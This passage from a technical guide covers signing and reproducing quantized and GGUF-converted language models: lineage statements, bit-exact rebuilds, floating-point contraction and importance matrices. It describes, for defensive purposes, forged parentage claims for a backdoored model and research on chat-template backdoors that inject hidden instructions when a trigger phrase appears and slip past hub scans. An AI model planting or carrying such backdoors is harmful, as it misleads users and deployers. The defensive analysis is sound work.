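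If the producer's signature covered that file, the signature check would fail as soon as the hub added its line, even though nobody had changed the weights. The company also couldn't delete a record that the signature covered, even one it didn't need, without discarding the signature too.

When the derivative is a folder, its lineage statement has to contain the folder's root digest. The statement can't be one of the files the digest covers, because the author would then have to finish the statement before computing the digest that goes in it.

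Keeping each record in its own file avoids the changed digest, but the signing program still rejects a folder with an extra file by default. *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures* (ralphbean, 2025) offered code that would leave such records out of the signature by default. The project put it on hold in April 2026 to wait for Maruseac's more general proposal about which files to exclude.

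In *Implement append functionality for claims.jsonl attestations*, ralphbean describes a related change that made the signing program add each new signature to a shared file. For compatibility, the program read only the file's last line when verifying. If that line were a test result or a lineage statement, the program would presumably have missed the model signature further up. ralphbean closed this change in April and moved the work into another one.

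The project still needs some kind of shared file. Maruseac told OpenSSF in July 2026 that without one, a model that has gone through many transformations could come with a few weight files and tens of files of signatures and claims. The format was still under discussion, partly because somebody could delete a line from the file and partly because some tools won't understand every type of claim.

Until the project settles this, the volunteer should publish the lineage statement next to the model's folder, not inside it, and say on the model card where to find it. Container registries, which many companies use to distribute software, offer a cleaner solution because the volunteer can upload the statement separately and attach it to the model without changing the model's digest.

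### False claims of parentage

A valid signature on a lineage statement proves only that the signer made this claim about this exact file. An attacker can train a backdoor into some other model, quantize it, copy the root digest from IBM's public signature file, and sign a statement that Granite is the parent. The attacker needs neither IBM's consent nor a copy of Granite. A deployer who checks everything will find valid signatures from IBM on the parent and from the attacker on the derivative, but the only evidence linking the two models is the attacker's false statement. Sharif's draft lists false claims of this kind as a threat.

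A statement can also mislead by leaving something out. SLSA requires only a best effort at listing dependencies, even at its strictest commonly used level. Someone quantizing a model could merge an adapter into it first and name only the true parent, and every digest in the statement would still be correct.

Because in-toto identifies files only by digest, anyone can also sign a statement about a file that isn't theirs. A stranger could claim that the volunteer's file came from a different parent, perhaps to suggest that the volunteer used a stolen model. A deployer should therefore decide beforehand whose lineage statements to accept, usually only those from the party that signed the derivative.

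**Pointing to the parent's signature.** The example statement includes the digest of IBM's signature file, and Sharif's record includes the parent's signature itself. Either lets the deployer confirm that IBM signed a model with the parent's digest. This check catches an honest quantizer who started from a tampered download, because the tampered copy's digest won't match anything IBM signed. It also exposes an invented parent. It doesn't stop the attacker above, who named a genuine parent and copied its digest correctly. It is still worth doing because it takes the quantizer almost no effort and mistakes are probably more common than attacks.

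**Countersigning by the parent's publisher.** IBM could sign its own statement that the volunteer's file is a quantization of Granite. This needs no new format, because in-toto lets any number of parties sign statements about the same digest, and CoSAI expects others to add claims to a model after its release. The attacker would have to deceive IBM or steal its credentials to get such a statement.

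A countersignature gives the deployer evidence from a second party only if IBM checked the file before signing, either by repeating the quantization and getting the same file or by comparing the weights in some other way. If IBM signed on request, it has only added a better-known name to the volunteer's claim. Checking takes work, and a single quantizer may publish two dozen versions of one model, so publishers will probably countersign for a few partners at most. Deployers can therefore infer very little about a file from a missing countersignature. A publisher willing to do this much checking might prefer to make and sign the popular versions itself.

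A volunteer who signs through Sigstore's log can't later deny having claimed a particular parent, and naming different parents to different users would leave two entries in the log. The parent's publisher could also find a false claim there.

IBM can't find the attacker's statement by watching the log for its own name, because the attacker signs under a different name and only mentions IBM's model. IBM would have to search for its model's digest among the parents listed in other people's statements. It would need the statements themselves, because a log entry may hold only a statement's digest. Maruseac hopes to feed signed records into GUAC, an OpenSSF tool that maps how software components depend on each other, to find every model that depends on a bad dataset. The same map could show a publisher every model said to descend from its own, if the signers publish their statements. An attacker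 has no reason to publish, and can sign with an ordinary key that leaves no trace in any log. Deployers can remove that option by refusing lineage statements that have no log entry.

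## Converting the file format and checking the conversion

A deployer can check a lineage statement by repeating the transformation and comparing the result with the published file. Format conversion is the easiest transformation to repeat because it involves no training and little arithmetic. An ordinary computer can do it without a graphics processor, as long as the disk has room for both copies of the model.

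### From a safetensors folder to a GGUF file

The developers of ggml, the library underneath llama.cpp, publish the GGUF specification as *gguf.md*. A GGUF file starts with a short identifier and counts of its settings and tensors. The settings follow as key-value pairs, then a table of every tensor's name, shape, number type and position. The weights fill the rest of the file. Below, "header" means everything before the weights.

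To convert a Granite model, llama.cpp's converter does the following:

1. It reads the configuration, identifies the architecture, and writes settings such as the number of layers and the context length into the header.
2. It renames the tensors. For example, `model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight` becomes `blk.0.attn_q.weight`.
3. It reorders the rows of some attention tensors. Both formats encode a word's position by rotating pairs of values, but they pair different rows. In a group of 128 rows, the converter changes the order from 0, 1, 2, 3 to 0, 64, 1, 65, and so on.
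4. It changes the number type of the weights where necessary.
5. It copies the tokenizer's vocabulary and the chat template into the header, along with details from the model card such as the license.

Renaming and reordering leave every value intact, but a few architectures also require arithmetic. For Gemma models, the converter adds 1 to certain normalization weights. For the Mamba layers in IBM's hybrid Granite models, it exponentiates some values stored as logarithms. Two versions of a math library can round an exponential differently in the last bit, so rebuilding a hybrid model exactly may also require the same library version.

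### Changing the number type

Many providers publish weights in bfloat16, while GGUF publishers often offer float16. Both formats take 16 bits. bfloat16 uses 8 bits for the exponent, which sets the range, and 7 for the fraction, which sets the precision, while float16 uses 5 for the exponent and 10 for the fraction. Converting one to the other can therefore alter some weights.

| Conversion | Effect on the values |
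|---|---|
| Either 16-bit type to float32 | None |
| bfloat16 to float16 | None for sizes from about 0.0000076 to 65,504. Smaller values may lose precision or become zero, and larger ones become infinite |
| float16 to bfloat16 | Keeps the range but rounds off up to three bits of precision |
| float32 to bfloat16 | Keeps the range but rounds off most of the precision |
| float32 to float16 | Loses precision and range |

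Converting from bfloat16 to float16 usually does very little harm. If a tensor's weights follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, rounding can affect only the smallest, about 3 in 10,000, and it changes each of those by at most 0.00000003. Debian's manual page for llama.cpp's quantizer (Debian, 2026) lists the effect on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, as +0.0020 for Mistral-7B with float16 and −0.0050 with bfloat16. Both are negligible. But the two types arrange their bits differently, so a tensor's digest changes even if every value stays the same.

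A "16-bit" file also usually contains some 32-bit tensors. An early converter, llama.cpp's *convert hf to gguf*, stored normalization weights and one-dimensional tensors in 32 bits. The change history in llama.cpp's *gguf-py* shows that developers later changed which weights stay in 32 bits, so different converter versions can produce different tensor bytes.

The converter can choose the output type automatically, but its choice may also depend on the version. In 2024, llama.cpp added a rule that selects float16 if the model's first tensor is float16, and bfloat16 otherwise. In December 2025, the contributor taronaeo proposed searching past the first tensor for a 16-bit one and defaulting to float16 if there is none. A model stored entirely in float32 would become bfloat16 under the 2024 rule and float16 under taronaeo's. Whoever runs the conversion should therefore specify the type explicitly.

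### Reproducing a published 16-bit file

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) tested whether an outsider could reproduce bartowski's published GGUF conversion of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. They downloaded a fixed revision of Alibaba's safetensors files and model card, then ran the llama.cpp release that bartowski had named. The result matched bartowski's float16 file bit for bit, on a different machine and in two separate runs.

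Liu and Tsai then repeated the conversion with a much newer llama.cpp release. The weights were identical again, but the header differed, so the digest of the whole file changed.

Alibaba published this model in bfloat16, so the match also shows that a lossy conversion can still be repeatable. Rounding to float16 follows a fixed rule for each number, so everyone who applies it gets the same result. Quantization is harder to reproduce because the program searches for a good scale for each block of weights.

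Liu and Tsai tested this step on only one repository, a Qwen2.5 model with a conventional architecture that needs no arithmetic beyond rounding during conversion. Their result makes it likely that similar models convert reproducibly, but it is weaker evidence about hybrid models.

An unrecorded edit can also prevent a match. InstructLab's conversion guide, *Optional*, has users first patch the converter to work around a bug. The patched version writes one tensor twice under different names, so anyone who rebuilt the file with the official converter would get one tensor fewer. Edits to the parent's settings matter too. For example, IBM corrects an architecture name in the configuration of some vision models before converting them.

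### Hashing the whole file or only the tensors

Whether a deployer should accept a file like Liu and Tsai's second conversion depends on what changed in the header.

OMS signatures use whole-file digests, which cover the weights, tokenizer, chat template and settings. Correcting only the license field therefore invalidates the signature.

Tensor digests cover only the weights. llama.cpp's *llama-gguf-hash* describes a tool that computes one digest for each tensor and another for all of them together, so users can confirm that a header update left the weights unchanged or find which tensor differs. Users should select SHA-256, because the tool's default hash function is built for speed and not for resisting attackers. Debian's *llama-gguf-hash* manual page (2026) still lists the SHA-256 option and one for checking a file against a saved list of digests.

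Tensor digests can reveal copies that whole-file digests miss. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) examined the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. One Phi-3.5 file from the library also appeared in three places on Hugging Face. Two of those copies were byte-identical, but the third had a different header and could be identified as a copy only by comparing the tensors.

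To compare tensors, Patodiya's original check hashed them in file order and reported every rebuilt file as different, even though the weights matched. Ignoring the order fixed this. Patodiya also compared each tensor's shape and number type, which a digest of the weights alone doesn't cover because they are in the header. The same bytes read as another number type are different weights.

More seriously, an attacker can rewrite the chat template or scramble the vocabulary without changing any tensor digest. A publisher should therefore sign the whole file and list the tensor digests in the lineage statement as additional evidence. A deployer who rebuilds the file compares whole-file digests first. If those differ but all the tensors match, the deployer should compare the two headers field by field and accept only differences with a known explanation, such as a field that newer converters add.

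### Chat templates

The chat template is a small program that runs on every request, before the model receives any text. Whoever controls it can insert instructions that users never see, though users tend to think of it as formatting.

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) built backdoors this way without changing the weights. Their altered templates behaved normally until a user's message contained a chosen phrase, and then added hidden instructions for the model. Across 18 models, the phrase cut average factual accuracy from 90% to 15%. They measured no loss of quality when the phrase was absent, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the backdoor.

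Fogel and colleagues uploaded several of these files to Hugging Face and later removed them. The site's security scans look for malware and unsafe code, and they raised no warning about the backdoor, which used only ordinary template commands.

Wang, Li and colleagues (*BadTemplate*, 2026) put similar backdoors in the template that accompanies a model's tokenizer, before any conversion to GGUF. The backdoors made models misclassify text with success rates of up to 100%, but results varied. On one set of product reviews, Mistral-Small chose the attacker's category no more often than chance. Hugging Face's scans missed these templates too, and a language model that Wang and colleagues used as a judge caught only a small fraction of them.

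The converter copies the template it receives, so converting a tampered folder carries the backdoor into the new file. A rebuild from the same folder would match that file and so wouldn't reveal the tampering. The volunteer can prevent this by verifying IBM's signature, which also covers the template, before converting.

A deployer can also extract the template from a GGUF file and compare it line by line with the provider's original. Fogel and colleagues recommend this and released a tool for it. Both inserted conditions and legitimate fixes like Unsloth's show up as differences, so somebody has to read them. Automated searches for suspicious patterns are less reliable because an attacker can disguise the code.

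Hubs could do much of this reading for everyone. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates among more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, so reviewing each new template once seems feasible. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, but neither had committed to a fix by the time of publication.

A missing template can also make a model perform much worse. Patodiya tested two community files of a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model. Neither file had a template, so Ollama used a generic one, and the files solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming tasks. With the model's own format, they solved 98 and 101.

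### Tokenizers

Before a tokenizer looks up tokens, it splits the text using a set of rules called a pre-tokenizer. GGUF files store only the name of these rules, and the rules are in llama.cpp. The converter finds the name by comparing the model's tokenizer with a list of known ones. The llama.cpp script *convert hf to gguf update* generates this part of the converter, so an old converter may not recognise a new tokenizer.

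llama.cpp doesn't support the pre-tokenizer of Agaram, a Tamil language model. According to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), its developers declared the closest supported one instead, which differs only in how it treats two invisible characters that control how letters join. In their check, the GGUF files produced the same tokens as the original tokenizer on all 961 test items. They disclosed the difference and released the conversion script and the check so others can repeat both.

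Of the 305 official Ollama files that Patodiya tested, 26 don't specify a pre-tokenizer, so llama.cpp uses a generic one. Twelve of the 26 are versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model. The generic pre-tokenizer changed 6 to 8% of the tokens in that model's prompts, and every version performed badly, including the 16-bit one. The other 14 files worked, so Patodiya does not conclude that the missing pre-tokenizer setting caused the failures.

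### Faithful files that do not work

Patodiya's full study covered 327 GGUF files of models that can write code: the 305 from Ollama's library and 22 popular community files from Hugging Face. It tested each file on 15 short programming tasks. It then ran a 164-task benchmark on the files that scored far below a high-precision version of the same model.

Six official files solved none of the 164 tasks, and a seventh solved 6. All seven were heavily quantized versions of models with at most 4 billion parameters. They produced text at normal speed, without crashing or refusing. One output was a Python function with a name and a description but no code.

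The first version of the study called five of these files defective conversions. Patodiya withdrew that verdict in a revision after rebuilding the five from the original weights. Every tensor matched once Patodiya had set some tensors in the Phi-3.5 file to the number type that Ollama's copy uses, so these five files were exact quantizations of their parents. The other two, both versions of Llama 3.2 1B, remain unexplained.

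The main problem was the quantization recipe, which did not use an importance matrix. When Patodiya added one, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model went from solving no tasks to solving between 76 and 113 at three of its four failing sizes. The earlier verdict was wrong because Patodiya had compared Ollama's files with bartowski's, which do use an importance matrix. A difference between two publishers' files doesn't show that either one is corrupt unless both used the same recipe.

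Neither a valid signature nor a matching rebuild would have revealed the problem. Ollama was still distributing the five files unchanged in October 2026, two months after Patodiya's first tests.

A short functional test would have caught them. Patodiya's 15 tasks take about 30 seconds per file on one consumer graphics card. Patodiya examined 66 files that had passed and found no near-total failures. The tasks only cover Python, so a model intended for translation or medical questions needs different ones. A test this short can also miss a moderate loss of quality.

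### What to pin, record and test

The publisher of a conversion can follow these steps. A deployer can repeat them from the published record.

1. **Pin the parent.** Verify its signature and record its revision and root digest. Keep the model card from that revision, because the converter reads it.
2. **Pin the converter.** Record the llama.cpp commit, the versions of Python libraries such as PyTorch and Transformers, and every local patch or edit to the configuration.
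3. **Name the output type.** For a bfloat16 parent, choose bfloat16 unless the intended software can't read it. Record the full command.
4. **Convert twice.** Run the conversion on a second machine and compare whole-file digests. Sign the file, and put its SHA-256 tensor digests in the lineage statement.
5. **Compare the chat template** with the parent's, and record any deliberate change.
6. **Compare the tokens** that the original tokenizer and the GGUF file produce. Use text in the languages that users need, with code, unusual spacing and invisible characters.
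7. **Compare the outputs.** Give both models the same prompts and compare their logits, the scores they assign to each possible next token. llama.cpp's conversion guide warns that harmless numerical differences can occur, so decide on a tolerance beforehand.
8. **Try real tasks** with the program and chat template that users will actually run.

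## Quantizing a model so that others can reproduce the file

Quantization is harder to reproduce than a 16-bit conversion because the search for each block's scale can give different results on two machines, even with the same input file and the same version of llama.cpp. If a deployer's rebuild differs from the published file, the deployer can't tell from the digests whether somebody tampered with the file or compiled llama.cpp differently.

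Whoever quantizes a model can avoid most of this by changing one compiler setting and publishing a few more details than people usually do.

### How a k-quant stores weights

k-quants are a family of llama.cpp formats that run from Q2_K to Q6_K. The number gives the bits in each weight's code. The contributor ikawrakow added them in June 2023. Q4_K divides the weights into superblocks of 256, and each superblock into eight blocks of 32. For each superblock it stores:

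- a 4-bit code *q*, from 0 to 15, for every weight (128 bytes);
- a 6-bit scale *s* and a 6-bit minimum *m* for every block (12 bytes);
- two 16-bit multipliers, *d* and *e*, for the whole superblock (4 bytes).

This makes 144 bytes for 256 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight. A program that runs the model restores each weight as

*w* ≈ *d* × *s* × *q* − *e* × *m*

The product *d* × *s* is the step between neighbouring values. A smaller step represents weights more precisely but covers a narrower range, because the largest code is 15. The minimum shifts the range to where the block's weights lie.

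Q4_K_M, which appears in many file names, is a preset that assigns a format to each tensor. *LookAtMyQuant* (2026), an article about a quantization tool, explains that the preset keeps most matrices at about 4.5 bits and stores a few tensors in Q6_K. The full list of tensors and their formats is called the per-tensor recipe. A publisher can change the preset's recipe and still call the file Q4_K_M.

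### Searching for a scale

The obvious scale is the largest weight divided by the largest code. It restores the largest weight exactly but often fits the others badly.

In a toy example, a block has three weights, 9.4, 12.4 and 25.0, and uses 2-bit codes from 0 to 3 with no minimum. The obvious scale is 25.0 ÷ 3, or about 8.3, but the program also tries 7.8 and 8.8. For each scale, it rounds every weight to the nearest code, multiplies that code by the scale, and adds up the squared errors.

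| Scale | Codes | Restored weights | Squared errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 | 1, 2, 3 | 7.8, 15.6, 23.4 | 2.56 + 10.24 + 2.56 | 15.36 |
| 8.3 | 1, 1, 3 | 8.3, 8.3, 24.9 | 1.21 + 16.81 + 0.01 | 18.03 |
| 8.8 | 1, 1, 3 | 8.8, 8.8, 26.4 | 0.36 + 12.96 + 1.96 | 15.28 |

The obvious scale does worst because 12.4 falls almost halfway between two of its values. The scale 8.8 does best by a small margin, and 7.8 gives the middle weight a different code.

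llama.cpp does much the same for a real Q4_K block. It tries about twenty candidates, adjusts the scale and minimum to suit the codes that each one produces, and keeps the candidate with the smallest error. If the quantizer supplies an importance matrix, the program multiplies each squared error by that weight's importance. Should the middle weight in the toy block count double, 7.8 would win clearly, by 25.60 to 28.24.

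### How a fused operation changes the codes

To add up the squared errors, the program repeatedly computes total + error × error. The 32-bit numbers used here hold only about seven significant digits, so the computer has to round. A program can round the product, add it to the total and round again. Many processors also have a fused multiply-add instruction, which does both operations and rounds only once. Replacing a separate multiplication and addition with the fused instruction is called floating-point contraction. Some compilers do this by default because it is faster and usually slightly more accurate.

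A hypothetical computer that keeps three digits runs the search on the toy block. The entries below are the running totals after each weight.

| Scale | Separate rounding | Fused |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8 | 2.56, 12.8, 15.4 | 2.56, 12.8, 15.4 |
| 8.8 | 0.36, 13.4, 15.4 | 0.36, 13.3, 15.3 |

The difference arises at the second weight under scale 8.8. With separate rounding, 12.96 becomes 13.0, and 0.36 + 13.0 = 13.36 becomes 13.4. The fused instruction adds the unrounded 12.96 and gets 13.32, which becomes 13.3. (The scale 8.3 comes to 18.0 either way and loses.)

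Suppose the search starts at 7.8 and moves to another scale only if the error is smaller. With separate rounding, 7.8 and 8.8 tie, so the program keeps 7.8 and stores the codes 1, 2, 3. With the fused instruction, 8.8 gives a smaller error, so the program switches to it and stores 1, 1, 3. Two untampered builds of the same program therefore produce different files. The files are about equally accurate, with exact errors of 15.36 and 15.28.

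Ties this close are rare with seven digits, but a 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million superblocks, so some will occur. One changed block can also affect the other blocks in its superblock, because llama.cpp sets the superblock's multiplier from the largest of the eight block scales. If that scale changes, the program has to express the other seven using a new multiplier.

Liu and Tsai confirmed the effect on a real model. They quantized the same 16-bit, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 file on an arm64 Apple M4 and an x86 Linux machine, using llama.cpp release b10448 with default settings and no importance matrix. The two machines produced identical Q8_0 files but different Q4_K_M, Q5_K_M and IQ4_XS files. Q8_0 takes its scale directly from the largest weight in each block, so it has no search that differences between the machines could affect.

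Each build on each machine produced the same file ten times in a row in every format, so randomness between runs did not cause the differences. The headers also matched across machines, so all the differences were in the weights. The bytes that hold scales differed most often, at about 1.2 per thousand. Code bytes differed at 0.34 per thousand but made up 73% of the differing bytes, because a file contains far more of them. This fits the explanation that a changed scale then changes the codes.

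### Turning contraction off

The compiler setting `-ffp-contract=off` keeps multiplications and additions separate. With it, all four formats came out identical on Liu and Tsai's two machines.

The setting changed only the Apple output. The basic x86-64 instruction set has no fused multiply-add, so the default x86 build already rounded twice. arm64 has the instruction, and Apple's compiler used it. The compiler version can also matter. *Resolve #883 "Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour"*, from the mobile phone standards body 3GPP, records that Apple's compiler began contracting by default in version 14. "Non-BE" means not bit-exact. The developers of a codec noticed that their output had changed and turned contraction off with the same setting.

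Turning contraction off seems to have a negligible effect on quality. Liu and Tsai found that it raised the perplexity of the 1.5-billion-parameter model in Q4_K_M from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%. The standard error of the difference was 0.005, nearly as large as the difference, so there may be no true increase. They measured only one model, one format and one test text, but the toy block suggests that other models should fare similarly, because contraction mostly decides between scales that fit almost equally well.

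The GitHub user theadamdanielsson proposed making this the default in llama.cpp pull request 25353, opened in July 2026. (A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject.) The pull request applies the setting only to `ggml-quants.c`, the file that contains the quantization code. The maintainers had not merged it as of September 2026.

llama.cpp moves quickly. The Stack Sentinel's *llama.cpp performance by build* (2026) tested build b12648 on November 24, about 2,000 builds after the newest one in Liu and Tsai's experiments. Anyone who compiles the quantizer should therefore look at the build files of the version in hand, or simply add the setting to the compiler flags, which does no harm if it is already there. Either way, the setting belongs in the lineage statement.

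### Rebuilding published files

A quantized file depends on more than the parent and the compiler. Liu and Tsai write the process as

*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*)

Here *Q* is the quantized file and *T* is the transformation. *W* is the parent's weights, *θ* the per-tensor recipe, *C* the importance matrix, and *M* the tokenizer, chat template and other settings. *E* is the build environment. If a publisher omits any of these, anyone repeating the work has to guess it.

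Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four of bartowski's repositories to see how much guessing it takes to reproduce published files. Three held Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters, which bartowski quantized with llama.cpp release b9222. The fourth held a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model quantized with a much older release, b3772. These were favourable cases because each repository includes a full-precision GGUF file and the importance matrix, and each model card names the release.

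Liu and Tsai attempted the Q4_K_M and Q8_0 files from every repository, eight files in all. They started with only what the card disclosed, and then added the recipe and the compiler setting. They compared digests tensor by tensor, because the quantizer writes the local path of the importance matrix into the header, and two people rarely keep it in the same folder. (A quantizer who wants whole files to match can use a short relative path and publish the exact command.)

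The smallest model shows how the two missing details combine. Its Q4_K_M file has 335 tensors, and the table gives the number that matched.

| Build | Standard preset | bartowski's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| arm64, default | 140 | 193 |
| arm64 with contraction off, or x86 | 260 | 335 |

When the arithmetic was right but the standard preset was used, 75 tensors still failed to match because they were in the wrong number format. The Qwen3.5 models combine attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text. bartowski had kept the state-space tensors in 32 bits and stored various others in Q5_K, Q6_K or Q8_0, but the model card lists only "Q4_K_M".

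Even with the right recipe, contraction in the default Apple build caused 142 tensors not to match. When Liu and Tsai supplied both the recipe and the build details, every tensor matched.

Every GGUF header lists the number format of each tensor, so a deployer can read the recipe from the published file without asking bartowski for it. The x86 build or turning off floating-point contraction is then an easy guess to try.

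| File | Card alone, x86 | With recipe, x86 | With recipe, arm64, contraction off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 260 of 335 | All | All |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 260 of 335 | All | All |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 341 of 441 | All | All |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 170 of 339 | 170 of 339 | 141 of 339 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 299 of 335 | All | 334 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 299 of 335 | All | 334 of 335 |
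| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 393 of 441 | All | All |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | All | All | All |

Following the model card alone reproduced only one of the eight files and none of the Q4_K_M ones. Following the recipe with floating-point contraction turned off reproduced seven on x86 and five on arm64.

The two files that nearly matched on arm64 each differ in one tensor, which contains blocks where every weight is zero. Computing the codes for these blocks involves dividing zero by zero, and the two processor types round the result differently. The scale is also zero, so the restored weights are zero whatever the codes are, and the models behave identically. Because the files still differ, a lineage statement should include the processor type even when contraction is off.

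No rebuild of the 7-billion-parameter Q4_K_M file matched the published one. Release b3772 compiled its quantization code for the build machine's processor, so the output can depend on that processor's instruction set. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of processor, compiler and contraction setting, and the best reproduced 170 of 339 tensors. Four rebuilds of a smaller Qwen2.5 model from the same release gave three different results, none of which matched bartowski's file. Both published files may be genuine, but without a record of the machine that made them, an outsider can only guess which setup would reproduce them.

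A newer Granite model, the 3-billion-parameter granite-4.2-3b, did better. Bartowski quantized it with release b10603, and the rebuild matched 263 of 363 tensors from the card alone and all 363 with the recipe. Bartowski had raised this model's attention tensors to Q5_K and Q6_K, so the recipe for Qwen3.5 would not have helped. Liu and Tsai also rebuilt all 23 quantized versions of the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on x86. They matched all 23 with the recipes but none by following the format name.

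Everything that matched came from one publisher, who used the ordinary llama.cpp quantizer and published the inputs. This shows that k-quants can be reproduced in practice, but not how often an outsider would succeed with other publishers.

### Why the recipe needs a record

Publishers have good reasons to depart from the presets. *LookAtMyQuant* measures how much compressing each part of a model changes the output, then picks the formats that do the least damage within a given file size. In one small Gemma model, compressing a single matrix of 400,000 weights to 3 bits did about as much damage as compressing the last 20 layers. The developer then made a 3.39-gigabyte GGUF file using only llama.cpp's own formats. The KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's was 0.012, compared with 0.160 for a Q4_K_M file of the same size (zero means the predictions are identical). The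 developer did not distribute this file, so anyone who wants it has to follow the recipe.

Unsloth also selects formats layer by layer in its "Dynamic" files, and makes its importance matrix available. For its Qwen3.8-27B release, it removed an optional prediction module from the smaller files to save about 500 megabytes. This is reasonable, but the removal has to be recorded in the lineage statement, because a rebuild from the full parent would contain tensors that the published file lacks.

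A quantization recipe can also be reused on another model. spicyneuron's *Create optimized quants by using similar GGUFs as templates* offers a tool that uses an existing quantized file as a template for a new one. Unlike most quantized models, the tool's Python package comes with a signed in-toto statement that names the automated job that published it.

A complete recipe is not enough to reproduce a file if the publisher used another program to choose the codes. *GSQ* (2026) describes a method that further optimizes an existing k-quant file without changing its format. llama.cpp can run the result as usual, but its quantizer would never produce the same bytes. The lineage statement for such a file must also identify the optimizer and its settings, and the optimizer must be repeatable.

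### Shipping the importance matrix

Liu and Tsai used bartowski's own importance matrix in all these rebuilds. They also tested whether an outsider could recompute the matrix for the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, by running the stated release of llama.cpp on the full-precision file with the same sample text, whose digest matched.

The new matrix had the same 186 entries as the original, with the same token counts, but no entry's values matched exactly. The typical difference was about 5.5 parts in 100,000. The arm64 and x86 results also differed from each other, by about 2.2 parts in 100,000. Turning contraction off on arm64 changed nothing.

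Computing an importance matrix involves summing many products while the model runs. Because of rounding, the result depends on the order of the additions, which differs between processors and programs. bartowski may have used a graphics processor or some other setup that Liu and Tsai didn't test.

Differences this small still change the quantized file. When Liu and Tsai quantized the model with their own matrix and kept everything else the same, 141 of the 335 tensors came out different. Whoever quantizes a model therefore has to publish the matrix file itself, not just a description of the sample text, and put the file's digest in the lineage statement. A signature that only covers a folder containing the matrix doesn't establish which quantized file the matrix helped to make.

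Quantizing without an importance matrix removes this dependency but usually lowers quality. The loss can be severe at low bit counts, as it was for the near-useless small models in Ollama's library.

### How much publishers disclose

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each, preferably Q4_K_M, and downloaded only the header. They then checked for an obtainable full-precision source, the quantizer's version, the importance matrix if there was one, and any detail of the build environment.

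No repository had all four. The source weights and any importance matrix were obtainable for 148 repositories, including those whose stated base model is public elsewhere. The number fell to 111 if the repository itself had to include a full-precision GGUF file.

None of the 198 files recorded the build environment. GGUF has no standard field for it or for the quantizer version, so Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards. Nineteen cards listed the llama.cpp release, and 18 of those were written from two publishers' templates. No card listed the compiler, processor type or contraction setting used for quantization. Sixty mentioned hardware such as Apple Silicon, but only to explain how to run the model.

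The result of 0 of 198 measures disclosure, not whether the files can be reproduced. The 198 included the three Qwen3.5 files in Q4_K_M, and an ordinary x86 build reproduced all three using the card, the published inputs and the recipe in the header. Somebody willing to guess can therefore reproduce at least 3 of the 198 files. Nobody has measured how many of the others can be reproduced this way.

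The build environment may not affect some of the files. Of the 198 files, 154 were in k-quant or IQ formats that search for a scale. Liu and Tsai did not establish that the build environment affects the other 44, which were 23 files in Q8_0 or Q4_0, eight unquantized or image-related files, and 13 in custom formats.

They assumed that a file with no trace of an importance matrix was made without one, but llama.cpp lets whoever quantizes the model hide that record. The assumption therefore makes the files look better documented than they are.

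A deployer needs a record of the build environment only when a rebuild differs from the published file, because nobody could get the same digest by accident. The deployer can learn almost nothing from a mismatch alone, since a different compiler or processor could have caused it. If the record names both, the deployer can repeat the job under the same conditions, and has a reason for suspicion if the result still differs.

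### The comparison with Debian

Software distributors have worked for years on making files that others can reproduce. Debian, a Linux distribution, compiles its packages from public source code, and an independent project rebuilds them under deliberately varied conditions. Liu and Tsai report that over 96% of the packages in one recent Debian release for standard PC processors come out identical.

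Many of the differences that remain in such rebuilds are in incidental text, such as timestamps and folder names. For example, Reinholdtsen (2026) reported in *Bug#1113813* that a manual page in Debian's llama.cpp package still differed between test builds, although an earlier fix had given one of the program's options a constant description. Kastner (2026) replied in the same thread that the page belonged to a benchmarking tool that handled its options separately, and promised to fix it in the next upload.

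A packager can harmlessly replace a variable line in a manual page with a constant one, but this doesn't work for a k-quant because the variation is in the weights, which have no neutral replacement value. Two of Debian's other methods do apply to k-quants. The developers can keep the environment from affecting the file, which turning contraction off does on the platforms tested so far. Or the publisher can record the environment, as Debian does in a `.buildinfo` file for each package.

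A quantizer can save some work by running a published binary of llama.cpp and recording its digest. Anyone with the same type of processor can then run exactly the same program. But the digest only identifies the binary, so somebody on another platform still needs the source version and compiler settings to build an equivalent.

### Signed inputs and independent rebuilders

Most users will never rebuild a model themselves. Liu and Tsai propose an arrangement in which a few people do it for everyone:

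1. The quantizer turns contraction off, makes the file, and publishes the full-precision GGUF file and the importance matrix with it.
2. The quantizer signs a record of all the inputs: the digest of the source weights, the per-tensor recipe, the digest of the importance matrix, the tokenizer and other header contents, and the build environment.
3. Independent rebuilders download the inputs, repeat the quantization and compare the result with the published file.
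4. Each rebuilder signs the outcome, whether or not the files match, and adds it to a transparency log.
5. Users look up the file in the log and check the rebuilders' signatures.

Step 2 needs no new format. The earlier SLSA example for a 4-bit Granite file can hold the extra details. In this fragment, the names and values are again only illustrations:

```json
"externalParameters": {
  "parent": "ibm-granite/granite-8b",
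  "format": "Q4_K_M",
  "tensorTypes": {
    "blk.0.attn_v.weight": "Q6_K",
    "...": "..."
  },
  "compiler": "clang 17",
  "compilerFlags": "-ffp-contract=off",
  "processor": "arm64"
},
"resolvedDependencies": [
  { "name": "full-precision GGUF",
    "digest": { "sha256": "d2f0..." } },
  { "name": "importance matrix",
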